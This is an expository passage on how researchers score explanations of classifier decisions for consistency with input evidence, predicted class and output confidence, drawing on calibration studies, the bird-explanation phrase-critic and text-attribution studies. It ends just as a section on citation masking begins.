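# Scoring explanations of neural network classifier outputs for consistency with evidence and confidence

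## What is being scored when a classifier's explanation is scored?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs of birds into species. Training a neural network classifier on labelled examples adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody can tell why the classifier made a decision by reading those numbers, so researchers in explainable AI build methods that attach an explanation to each decision, such as a few highlighted words, a highlighted patch of an image or a sentence giving reasons.

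Two explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, so researchers also need ways to score explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic scores and sorted their contents into 41 groups. The three scores that matter here compare an explanation with the input, the class that the classifier chose, and the probability that it gave to that class, all of which an outsider can look up.

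### From class scores to output confidence

For each input the network computes one number per class, the class score (engineers call it a logit). Class scores can take any value, including negative ones. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The classifier normally predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its output confidence. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three scores keeps the predicted class the same but raises the output confidence to 0.87.

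Language models can also serve as classifiers. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) have a model answer with a single token (a word or letter such as "B") that stands for a class, and use that token's probability as the output confidence. A language model can also state its confidence in words, or hedge. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

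As the doubling example suggests, a network can get the class right and the confidence wrong. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of 100 predictions made at 0.9, about 90 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

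ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Ordinary training can worsen calibration because it minimises a loss that falls whenever the probability of the correct class rises. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, higher confidence can still reduce the loss. In one of the paper's 110-layer image classifiers, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

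Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found however that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on images like those they trained on. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant fitted on held-out data, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse.

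A language model's calibration depends heavily on the last stage of training. Yaldiz and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Before further training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 17 percentage points. Training on labelled answers reduced it to 4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers gave slightly better accuracy (88.8% against 88.1%) but left the ECE near 11, with most predictions still close to full confidence.

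A classifier's output confidence may itself be wrong, so an explanation can agree with it perfectly and still mislead a reader about how likely the prediction is to be correct. Low confidence is also ambiguous. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers sometimes read a spread-out set of probabilities as a warning of likely error and sometimes as a sign that people would disagree about the label.

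### What an explanation can look like

An attribution gives each word or image region a number, which can be negative, for its contribution to a class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) includes an example in which a patient's sneezing and headache count towards the class "flu" and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main ways of computing these numbers. Gradient methods use the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each part of the input, which measures how strongly a tiny change there would move the output. Occlusion, a cruder method, deletes or masks one word or region at a time and records how far the probability of the class drops. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change in the output when a word is added to different groups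 of the other words.

LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many random combinations of words or regions and records the class probability each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting variants close to the original most heavily, and the fitted weights are the attribution. LIME aims for local fidelity, which means the weighted sum should behave like the classifier for inputs near the original but need not do so elsewhere.

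A rationale is a set of words or sentences selected from the input as the grounds for a decision, with no scores attached. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring words, for example, turns an attribution into a rationale, but the reader can no longer see how much those words mattered.

Concept lists name properties that bear on the class, such as a red eye or a pointed beak. They are easy to read but laborious to produce. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) object in *Generating Visual Explanations* that experts have to annotate the properties and revise the list for each additional class.

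A written explanation consists of newly generated sentences, so it can mention things that the input does not contain. Some systems predict the class first and then explain it, some write the explanation first and infer the class from it, and some produce both together. Language models often explain their own classifications, either afterwards or as step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

### The three checks

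The evidence check scores whether the evidence cited in the explanation is in the input. The class check scores whether people, or a stand-in for them, can identify the predicted class from the explanation. The confidence check scores whether the explanation is consistent with the output confidence.

The pairing of an evidence check with a class check goes back to Hendricks and colleagues, who required an explanation of a bird photograph to be both "image relevant" and "class relevant". An explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For a photograph of a western grebe, a caption that mentions a large bird with a white neck and a black back is true of the picture, but it would fit a Laysan albatross equally well. A textbook definition of the western grebe identifies the species but may mention features that the photograph does not show. Mentioning the red eye, when it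 is visible, satisfies both requirements.

Checking an explanation against the evidence is most useful when the explanation is a text or a list of concepts, because these can mention things that are not in the input. Highlighted words always come from the input, so researchers commonly check instead whether they match the words that human annotators marked as relevant.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) proposed the confidence check, which they called "confidence indication", in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They reasoned that if a classifier has found a pattern that strongly indicates one class, the words in that pattern should have high attribution scores for that class and low scores for the others. If it has found no such pattern, no class should have words with high scores. An observer should therefore be able to estimate the output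 confidence from the gap between the scores for the predicted class and the scores for the other classes.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to people, and faithful to the degree that it reports what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They also insist on measuring faithfulness without human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the classifier and would not need the explanation. To show how explanations can be plausible without being faithful, they describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and runs after the classifier has decided. It tends to produce plausible sentences, but nothing in its training ties them to the decision.

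Language models that explain themselves raise the same worry. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), calls such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", partly because the model writes them without access to any record of how it reached its answer. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle sounds reasonable, but it cannot account for both choices.

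Conversely, an explanation can look wrong when it is probably right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine (a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network) to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had very likely learned to use a quirk of the message headers. The explanation passes the evidence check because the words are in the post. It would fail the class check because nobody would guess atheism from "Posting", but the fault would lie with the classifier.

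A low score on the class check therefore does not show whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a bad explanation method or a bad classifier can produce an unreasonable-looking explanation, and that you cannot tell which is responsible by looking at the explanation.

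### One picture, three checks

An image example in the LIME paper shows how the three checks can give different results for a single explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Google's Inception network a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network's top three classes were "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. For each class, LIME selected up to ten patches of the image that counted in favour of that class and greyed out the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from the "electric guitar" patches that the network had mistaken the acoustic guitar for an electric one "due to the fretboard".

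The fretboard is in the image, so the explanation passes the evidence check. But LIME returned patches, and the researchers supplied the word "fretboard". The check therefore tests their reading of the patches, and looking at the image confirms that reading.

The explanation does less well on the class check. Someone who saw only the highlighted patches would say "guitar" and easily rule out "Labrador", but would find it harder to choose between an electric and an acoustic guitar, since both have fretboards. The score would therefore depend heavily on which classes the test offered. Visible fretboards may have been more common in the network's training photographs of electric guitars, in which case the explanation could be faithful even though a human reader couldn't identify the class from it.

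The classifier's confidence in "electric guitar" is 0.32, only 0.08 ahead of the runner-up, so the explanation should show that the evidence for this class over its rivals is weak. Instead, the display shows the chosen patches in full colour, just as it would for a prediction made at 0.99. The weights behind the display are more informative, but the reader never sees them. LIME fits these weights to the class probability, so they should add up to roughly 0.32 if the fit is good.

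Much of the low confidence of 0.32 comes from competition between classes, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1. The two guitar classes together have a probability of 0.56, and the dog has another 0.21, so 0.32 doesn't mean that the network found little sign of a guitar. This competition is a good reason to compare attributions across classes, as Atanasova and colleagues do, instead of looking only at the predicted class.

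### Scoring an explanation or scoring a method

Each check can score a single explanation, as in the guitar example, or its scores can be averaged over many explanations to rank the methods that produced them. Most published experiments rank methods. For instance, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) defines evaluation as giving explanations scores that "reflect the quality of the explanation method".

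A high average score is evidence of how well a method tends to perform with a given classifier and kind of input, but it does not show whether a particular explanation is good. If 90% of a method's explanations pass the class check, a reader holding one of them still does not know whether it is among the 10% that fail. A good score for one explanation is also weak evidence about the method, particularly if a researcher picked the example. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

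A method's average score is also a poor guide to how well it will do on other tasks or classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, and a better classifier can make the same method's explanations look better. Ranking methods fairly requires holding the classifier and the data fixed, or varying them deliberately, as Atanasova and colleagues did with three tasks and three network designs.

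Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product reviews, using simple classifiers whose working features they knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those features on average. That average is a good reason to try LIME on other classifiers, but it doesn't show whether the fretboard caused Inception's 0.32 output.

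## How is it checked that the cited evidence is in the image?

Hendricks and colleagues turned their two requirements, image relevance and class relevance, into a training method and a set of scores. They built a text generator that receives a bird photograph and a classifier's predicted species, and writes a sentence to explain the prediction. For comparison, they built a description generator, which receives only the photograph, and a definition generator, which receives only the species name and therefore writes the same sentence for every photograph of that species.

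All three were trained on CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. People had written five sentences describing the bird in each photograph, but they had not been asked to explain why it belonged to its species.

### Training for both kinds of relevance

The explanation generator writes one word at a time, and training adjusts it to reduce two losses. The relevance loss measures how poorly the generator predicts the human sentences:

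L_R = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_t log p(w_{t+1} | w_0, …, w_t, I, C)

Here I is the photograph, C is the species, w_0 to w_t are the words so far, and N is the number of sentences in a training batch. The paper omits the minus sign, which the formula needs if training is to minimise the loss. The loss falls as the generator gives a higher probability to each next word the human writer used.

A generator with only this loss could settle for sentences like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which is accurate but fits many species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a discriminative loss. During training the generator produces a complete sentence w̃, and a second network estimates the species from that sentence alone. The probability that it gives to the correct species is the reward, R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃). Training then minimises

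L_R − λ · E[R_D(w̃)]

where E is the average over sentences that the generator might produce, and λ sets how much the reward counts. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the step of picking words, so the team used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes highly rewarded sentences more likely. The second network named the right species for only 22% of new human sentences. Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so even this network provided a useful signal.

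### What the 2016 scores measured

To score image relevance, Hendricks and colleagues compared each generated sentence with the human sentences about the same photograph. They used the standard text-similarity measures METEOR, which matches words and their synonyms, and CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. They scored class relevance in two ways. Class similarity is the sentence's CIDEr score against all the human sentences about the correct species. Class rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 species are ranked by that score. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences from five generators for 91 photographs.

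| Generator | Image relevance (CIDEr) | Class similarity (CIDEr) | Class rank (1 is best) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description (photograph only) | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Definition (species only) | 43.8 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Explanation, no discriminative loss | 44.7 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Explanation, no species input | 51.9 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
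| Full explanation generator | 56.7 | 52.3 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full generator scored best on every measure, including METEOR, where scores ranged only from 27.7 to 29.2. Its lead in the bird watchers' ratings was small, and two raters and 91 photographs are weak evidence.

The definition generator never received a photograph, yet it scored higher on image relevance than the description generator, which did. The discriminative loss also raised the full generator's score from 44.7 to 56.7, although the second network never received the photograph either.

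This is probably because birds of one species look alike, so people write similar sentences about them. A sentence typical of the species will share phrases with the human sentences about almost any photograph of it. CIDEr therefore measures resemblance to what people wrote, which is only loosely related to what is in the picture. Describing a visible feature that none of the writers mentioned does not raise the score, and inventing a feature may lower it very little if the rest of the sentence matches.

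### Why the generator could name absent features

The definition generator included a red spot on the head in every description of a downy woodpecker, though many but not all photographs of the species show one. The full generator included the spot for one photograph that showed it and omitted it for another that didn't.

However, the species name also strongly influenced the full generator. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head". Painted buntings are brightly coloured, and the generator had added colours that were not in the photograph. When a classifier misidentifies a bird, the generator likewise receives the wrong species name and may invent evidence for it.

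Both losses allow the generator to cite features that aren't in the image. If most human sentences about a species mention a red crown, the generator can reduce the relevance loss on most examples by predicting "red crown" from the species name. The discriminative reward goes up when a sentence names a distinctive feature, whether or not the bird in the photograph has it. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) noted that the earlier generator might justify a prediction with a common attribute "without even looking at the image". In *Faithful Attention Explainer*, Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci (2024) made the same criticism of generators trained with a reward for distinguishing classes.

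### The phrase-critic

The 2018 paper addressed this by keeping the generator and adding a separate network, the phrase-critic, to choose among the generator's sentences. The system works in five steps.

1. The 2016 generator produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A rule-based program splits each sentence into attribute phrases. It looks for two patterns: adjectives followed by a noun ("red and orange head"), and a noun followed by a verb and an adjective ("bird is black").
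3. A grounding model, which is a network that locates phrases in images, compares each phrase with a set of candidate boxes in the photograph. It returns the box that matches best, along with a matching score.
4. The phrase-critic takes all the phrases, boxes and matching scores for a sentence and produces one number, the sentence's relevance score.
5. The system discards sentences that the generator itself considers too improbable (a log-probability below −5) and picks the remaining one with the highest relevance score.

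The fourth step is necessary because raw matching scores are not comparable. A correct "yellow belly" can score much lower than a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has less distinct edges. The fifth step needs a fluency threshold because a sentence could otherwise rank first by repeating a phrase that matches well, such as "long neck".

To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed sentences that were wrong about a photograph. Sentences from other photographs worked badly: some were so different that the critic learned little from them, and others happened to be true of the new photograph too. So the team altered correct sentences by swapping colours, sizes or body parts. For example, "red head" might become "black head", and "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". They made ten false sentences for each photograph, paired each with a true one, and trained the critic with a ranking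 loss:

L_rank = max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

The loss is zero when the true sentence scores at least 1 point higher than the false one. In an illustration from *Grounding Visual Explanations*, a photograph of a cardinal scores 2.05 with "red beak" and 1.02 with "black beak". The gap is 1.03, so a training pair with these scores would produce no correction. If "black beak" scored 1.50 instead, the loss would be 0.45.

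### How much the critic helped

Hendricks and colleagues compared the critic with two simpler ways of choosing from the same candidate sentences: picking the most fluent one, or picking the one with the best average score from the grounding model. For 2,000 test photographs, crowd workers judged whether each phrase in the chosen sentence was visible, and a phrase counted as correct if at least two of three workers said it was.

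| Selection method | Correct phrases | Sentences with every phrase correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency only | 76.6% | 52.1% |
| Average grounding score | 76.3% | 49.9% |
| Phrase-critic | 78.0% | 62.0% |

The paper's running text gives slightly lower sentence figures, 51.5% for fluency and 59.7% for the critic. The grounding model alone did no better than selecting without the photograph, so the benefit came from training on the altered sentences.

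The critic raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points for whole sentences but by only 1.3 for individual phrases. The authors suggest that this is because they trained it to compare sentences. Both results can hold only if the remaining errors are concentrated in fewer sentences or the chosen sentences contain fewer phrases. Shorter sentences alone could explain much of the gain. If each phrase independently had a 77% chance of being right, 59% of two-phrase sentences would be fully correct, compared with 46% of three-phrase sentences.

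Even with the critic, nearly four sentences in ten contained a phrase that the workers rejected. In one failure, the system described a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit as having a red beak. Location errors were also common. CUB marks the position of each body part with a single point, and the critic's box contained the right point 96% of the time for the beak but 57% for the eye. This is a problem when a red eye distinguishes a western grebe from similar birds.

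The critic did much better on FOIL, a set of everyday photographs with captions, some of which contain one wrong word. After training on FOIL, it correctly classified 87% of captions as accurate or faulty, compared with 57% for the grounding model alone. It identified the wrong word in 74% of cases and replaced it correctly in 50%. In the paper's examples, the wrong word names an object, such as "boat" for "train", which may be easier to catch than a wrong colour on a small part of a bird.

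### Is everything cited visible, and is everything relevant cited?

The phrase-critic tests whether the things an explanation cites are in the photograph. It does not test whether the explanation leaves out something important. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, separate these as two directions, from explanation to input and from input to explanation. As scores, they can be written like this:

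support = cited features that are visible / all cited features

coverage = relevant visible features that are cited / all relevant visible features

Suppose a photograph of a robin shows four features that help identify it: an orange breast, a brown back, a white belly and a thin beak. One explanation mentions only the orange breast. Its support is 1/1, or 1.0, but its coverage is 1/4, or 0.25. Another explanation mentions all four features and adds a nest, eggs, a worm and a snowy branch, none of which are in the picture. Its coverage is 4/4, or 1.0, but its support is 4/8, or 0.5.

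Optimising only for support tends to favour short, safe sentences such as "this is a brown bird", while optimising only for coverage favours long lists. The 2016 measure, similarity to human sentences, mixes the two, so a low score doesn't show whether the generator invented something or left something out.

Coverage is harder to compute because somebody has to decide what is relevant. Hossain and colleagues had a language model list the visual concepts relevant to a question about an image, then calculated the share that the explanation mentioned. In one example, a multimodal model was asked for the relationship between a cow and a sheep, and it answered "symbiotic" when the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation had a support score of 0.333 and a perfect coverage score of 1.000. It got full coverage for mentioning the cow and the sheep, although the presence of the animals doesn't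 determine the relationship between them.

When 16 people with machine learning experience tried these scores, some questioned whether the listed concepts mattered, and one suggested giving the concepts different weights. A coverage score also depends on what whoever made the list considers relevant, and the classifier may have relied on something else (discussed in "Can an explanation pass all three checks and misdescribe the classifier?").

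### When people cite things that are not there

People also mention things that are not in the image when they explain their labels, often for good reasons. In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, Newman, Wang and colleagues asked 75 people to label 20 photographs and explain each label as if teaching a computer. The labels covered four concepts: "crossroads", "eating", "nightstand" and "old". Each concept had five photographs, three that showed it and two that did not. Participants had to spend at least a minute on each explanation.

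Of the 1,500 explanations, 26% mentioned objects or attributes that were not visible in the photograph. Of the individual concepts mentioned, only 7% were concrete but not visible, while 60% were concrete and visible and 33% were abstract, such as "style" or "technology". The average explanation mentioned 3.65 concepts, of which about 0.26 were concrete but not visible. Since 26% of explanations mentioned at least one such concept, those that did usually mentioned only one. As with the phrase-critic, the error rate for whole explanations is very different from the rate for their parts, so a report of an evidence check needs to specify which one it gives.

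Participants cited the absence of something as evidence more often when the answer was "no". One person said a photograph didn't show a nightstand because the tables were not beside a bed and "There are no lamps on the tables". Others first gave a general definition, such as "A nightstand is a small table placed beside a bed", which is not a claim about the photograph.

The 26% therefore does not measure how often claims are false. It also comes from people who believed they were teaching a computer, and 77% of them said they would have explained their labels differently to a person.

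### Does absence always count against an explanation?

A feature's absence from the image counts against an explanation that presents the feature as visible. For example, if a bird has no red crown, an explanation that cites one is wrong about the evidence, but an explanation that points out its absence is right. A check that only looks for a red crown in the image would give both explanations the same low score.

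In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues used low phrase-critic scores as evidence that a feature is absent from an image. To explain why a crested auklet was not a red-faced cormorant, their system collected typical cormorant features, found the one that scored lowest on the auklet photograph, and negated it to produce "does not have a long flat bill". However, the critic might also give a low score to a feature that is present but hard to locate, and the system would then wrongly report it as absent.

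Mentions of features hidden from view are harder to score. A western grebe photographed from behind still has a red eye, so a sentence that mentions it is true of the bird. But the classifier received only the pixels, so the eye could have influenced it only through an association with the visible parts. The mention should therefore count against an explanation of the classifier's decision, even though it is true. General definitions need a different test, such as checking them against a field guide, because a photograph cannot confirm them.

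An evidence check therefore has to work out what an explanation claims before it looks for anything in the image. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that decides whether an image supports or contradicts a statement. When the image contradicts the statement, a language model extracts a phrase for what the image shows instead, and a detector called Grounding DINO draws a box around that part of the image. When the image leaves the statement undecided, the system draws no box. An evidence check could similarly handle an explanation that says a wing is not black by pointing to the red wing in the image.

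### Automatic checks since 2025

Recent checks mostly replace the phrase-critic with a general multimodal model. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o turns an explanation into yes/no questions about visible details and answers each one from the image. The share of "yes" answers is the score, called visual fidelity, which measures the support direction. Unlike the phrase-critic, this method needs no training on altered sentences. He, Srinivasan and colleagues developed it for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, but the multiple-choice version of that task is close to classification.

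Three experts also reviewed the 210 questions that GPT-4o produced for 100 explanations, to measure the check's own errors. They found that 95.2% of the questions were properly grounded in the explanation and the image, and that 95.0% of the answers were correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 90% of questions are free of both. With roughly two questions per explanation, the check would then make at least one error on about one explanation in five.

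The automatic score did less well in a separate comparison with human judgement. Two experts rated 100 explanations, and He and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68 between the two experts, but only 0.51 and 0.49 between each expert and the automatic score.

The method also doesn't check claims that something is absent, because its instructions tell GPT-4o to avoid questions about things the explanation describes as not present. An explanation therefore gets no credit for correctly citing a missing feature and no penalty for wrongly denying a visible one. *VisExMEM* (2026), a method for scoring image captions, includes negation in its instructions. It splits a caption into single claims and has a multimodal model score each one and mark the evidence with boxes. The instructions also tell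 the model not to rate a claim highly just because the things it names appear in different parts of the picture. This covers cases such as the red fruit and the black beak, where the colour was in the photograph but belonged to something else.

An explanation can get a low score for making claims that no single photograph could confirm. In the cow and sheep example, claims about grazing and animal relationships were part of the reason the support score was 0.333. Hossain and colleagues treat this as a limit of the metric, because a good explanation sometimes has to draw on common sense.

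Another approach looks for signs of invention inside the model that wrote the text. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) measures conflict among the model's internal features to flag likely inventions. On questions about scenes, its AUROC was 71–73%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen invented answer than to a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would get 50%. The method saves compute because it needs no second model, but it would miss far too much to be the only check. A judge model can also rate an explanation for invented content on a scale from 1 to 5, as in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) (see "Can another model do the scoring?").

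The 5% error rate for GPT-4o's answers comes from everyday photographs and may not hold for birds. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma et al., 2026) tested 18 open-weight multimodal models on the CUB photographs. Its score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, with partial credit for near misses such as "red" for a brown wing. The models averaged 0.574 on questions about features such as wing colour, and the best scored 0.645. They averaged 0.341 on questions about which parts of the bird were visible.

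Those questions were multiple choice, with one right answer. An evidence check usually has no list of options, so it may be harder still. The study did not include the leading companies' closed models, which may do better. But an evidence check for bird explanations depends on these two abilities, and a model that often fails to tell which parts are visible cannot reliably catch an explanation that cites a hidden part.

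Measuring the image directly might help check claims about colour. *ToolFG* (2026) gives a multimodal model a set of small programs for telling similar classes apart, including one that takes the name of a bird part and returns a histogram of the colours in it. Anyone can then check a claim about a yellow breast against pixel values. The program still has to find the right part first, and the phrase-critic's boxes were wrong most often on small parts such as the eye.

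## How is it checked that the cited evidence is in the text?

Cited evidence is easier to check in a text than in a photograph because a program can search the text for words. If an explanation quotes "a waste of two hours" from a film review, a search shows whether the reviewer wrote that. Checking is harder when the explanation paraphrases the evidence.

### Highlighted words pass automatically

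*FRAME* (2022), a study of ways to score written explanations, says they "can have arbitrary content, style, and length". But highlighted words always come from the input, so a perfect evidence score for them is uninformative. It is more useful to compare the highlighted words with those that people marked (see "Can an explanation pass all three checks and misdescribe the classifier?") or to ask people to guess the class from the highlighted words (see "Can people name the predicted class from the explanation alone?").

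A language model's input contains instructions, descriptions of the classes and formatting marks as well as the text to be classified. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, found that attribution methods often gave the highest scores to structural tokens, such as the mark for the beginning of the text. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that when language models list the words most important to their classification, they frequently include words from the prompt, such as those describing the labels. Searching for the cited words only in the text to be classified would catch both problems.

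A language model can also miscopy the words it selects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, told 14 language models to answer medical questions with exact quotations from clinical guidelines. Allowing for small formatting differences, all of claude-opus-5's quotations matched the source, compared with 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's and 66.2% of gpt-4.1-mini's.

Written explanations can go wrong in more ways. *ReSS* (2026), which is about classifying table rows, distinguishes mentions of features that aren't in the input, wrong values for features that are, and invalid comparisons. An explanation of a loan decision might cite a mortgage the applicant doesn't have, misstate the income, or describe the income as higher than the debt when it is lower. The score is the share of reasoning steps that contain such an error. These errors are easy to define for a table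 because every feature has a name and a value. A film review has no such list, so whoever designs the check must first decide what counts as evidence.

### Supporting and contradicting words

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) uses simple classifiers to make that decision. The explanations came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that labelled texts from three collections and gave reasons for each label. WikiOntology contains short descriptions of 15 kinds of entity, such as albums and companies. AG News contains news items on four topics, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 70,000 WikiOntology texts with 96.9% accuracy, 7,458 AG News items with 84.7% and 25,000 IMDB reviews with 96.5%.

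Patil then trained two linear classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, on the same tasks. A linear classifier has one weight for each class and each word or pair of adjacent words, and it adds up the contributions of those that occur in the text. The contribution of word f in text x to class c is

contribution = TF-IDF(f, x) · β_{c,f}

where β_{c,f} is the weight. TF-IDF is large when a word is frequent in the text but rare in the collection as a whole. Words with a positive contribution support the class, and words with a negative contribution contradict it. In a review with "a dull plot and a superb cast", for instance, "dull" would probably support the class "negative" and "superb" would contradict it.

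For each text Patil kept the strongest few words on each side and searched the explanation for them, treating forms such as "drags" and "dragged" as the same word. This gives two scores:

support coverage = supporting words that the explanation mentions / supporting words kept

contradiction coverage = contradicting words that the explanation mentions / contradicting words kept

With five words on each side and logistic regression as the reference, the averages were:

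| Collection | Support coverage, correct labels | Support coverage, wrong labels | Contradiction coverage, correct labels | Contradiction coverage, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| IMDB | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones. Patil calls this the support-contra asymmetry and measures it as

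Δ* = (support_correct − support_wrong) − (contradiction_correct − contradiction_wrong)

For WikiOntology that is 0.213 + 0.091, or about 0.30. It is 0.16 for AG News and 0.13 for IMDB. Patil suggests that IMDB scores are lower because sentiment is spread over many expressions, while a news topic often depends on a few telling words.

The direction of the result held with three, five or seven words and with either linear classifier, and all the reported 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The size is less certain. Replacing logistic regression with the support vector machine raises the AG News asymmetry from 0.16 to 0.27. For WikiOntology, the interval for the difference in support coverage runs from 0.143 to 0.280. This is too wide for an average over the roughly 2,170 errors that the reported accuracy implies, so it was probably computed from a smaller sample.

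### What the asymmetry can mean

These scores measure coverage, in the sense used for images above, not support. An explanation that mentioned all five supporting words and also a car chase that isn't in the text would still get full marks. Mentioning a contradicting word is also not always a fault. "The cast is superb, but the plot is too dull to save the film" is a better explanation of a negative label than one that leaves out the cast.

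The paper also defines supporting and contradicting words inconsistently, in some passages relative to the label that DeepSeek-R1 chose and in another relative to the class that the linear classifier predicted. The difference matters when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong. For example, if DeepSeek-R1 labels a negative review "positive" and cites "superb", while the linear classifier correctly predicts "negative", then "superb" contradicts the linear classifier's class but supports DeepSeek-R1's own answer. If contradicting words are instead those that oppose DeepSeek-R1's label, high contradiction coverage means that its explanations cite evidence against their own conclusion, which would be much more surprising. Patil's discussion describes the words as opposing the true label, which fits the less surprising reading better.

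The main limitation is that the words come from the linear classifiers, so they may not be the ones DeepSeek-R1 used. A linear classifier adds up the weights of words and short phrases, whereas a language model's output may also depend on sarcasm or an argument that runs over several sentences. Patil therefore describes the scores as measuring alignment with an external baseline, not faithfulness.

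To test whether the words affected DeepSeek-R1's labels, Patil deleted them from the AG News items and had the model label the items again. Accuracy was 84.75% without the supporting words, 85.37% without randomly chosen words and 87.68% without the contradicting words. Deleting the supporting words instead of random words turned 276 correct labels into wrong ones and 230 wrong labels into correct ones, a net loss of 46 correct labels out of 7,458 items.

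That is weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 relied on the supporting words, especially as it was just as accurate without them. The items may contain enough other clues to make up for the loss. Deleting the contradicting words had a larger effect, correcting 270 labels and making 98 correct ones wrong. But if the signs follow the linear classifier, this deletion removes words that count against that classifier's answer. Accuracy would then rise whenever the linear classifier is right more often than DeepSeek-R1, whatever role the words played in DeepSeek-R1's explanations.

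### Hiding a citation and recovering it

Explanations that cite their sources can be tested more directly. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) studied explanations of why a claim is true or false in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. They took 100 claims from PolitiHop, a collection that gives each claim a verdict and numbered evidence passages. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 wrote explanations of the verdicts, citing the passages by number.

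The test, called citation masking and recovery, works as follows.

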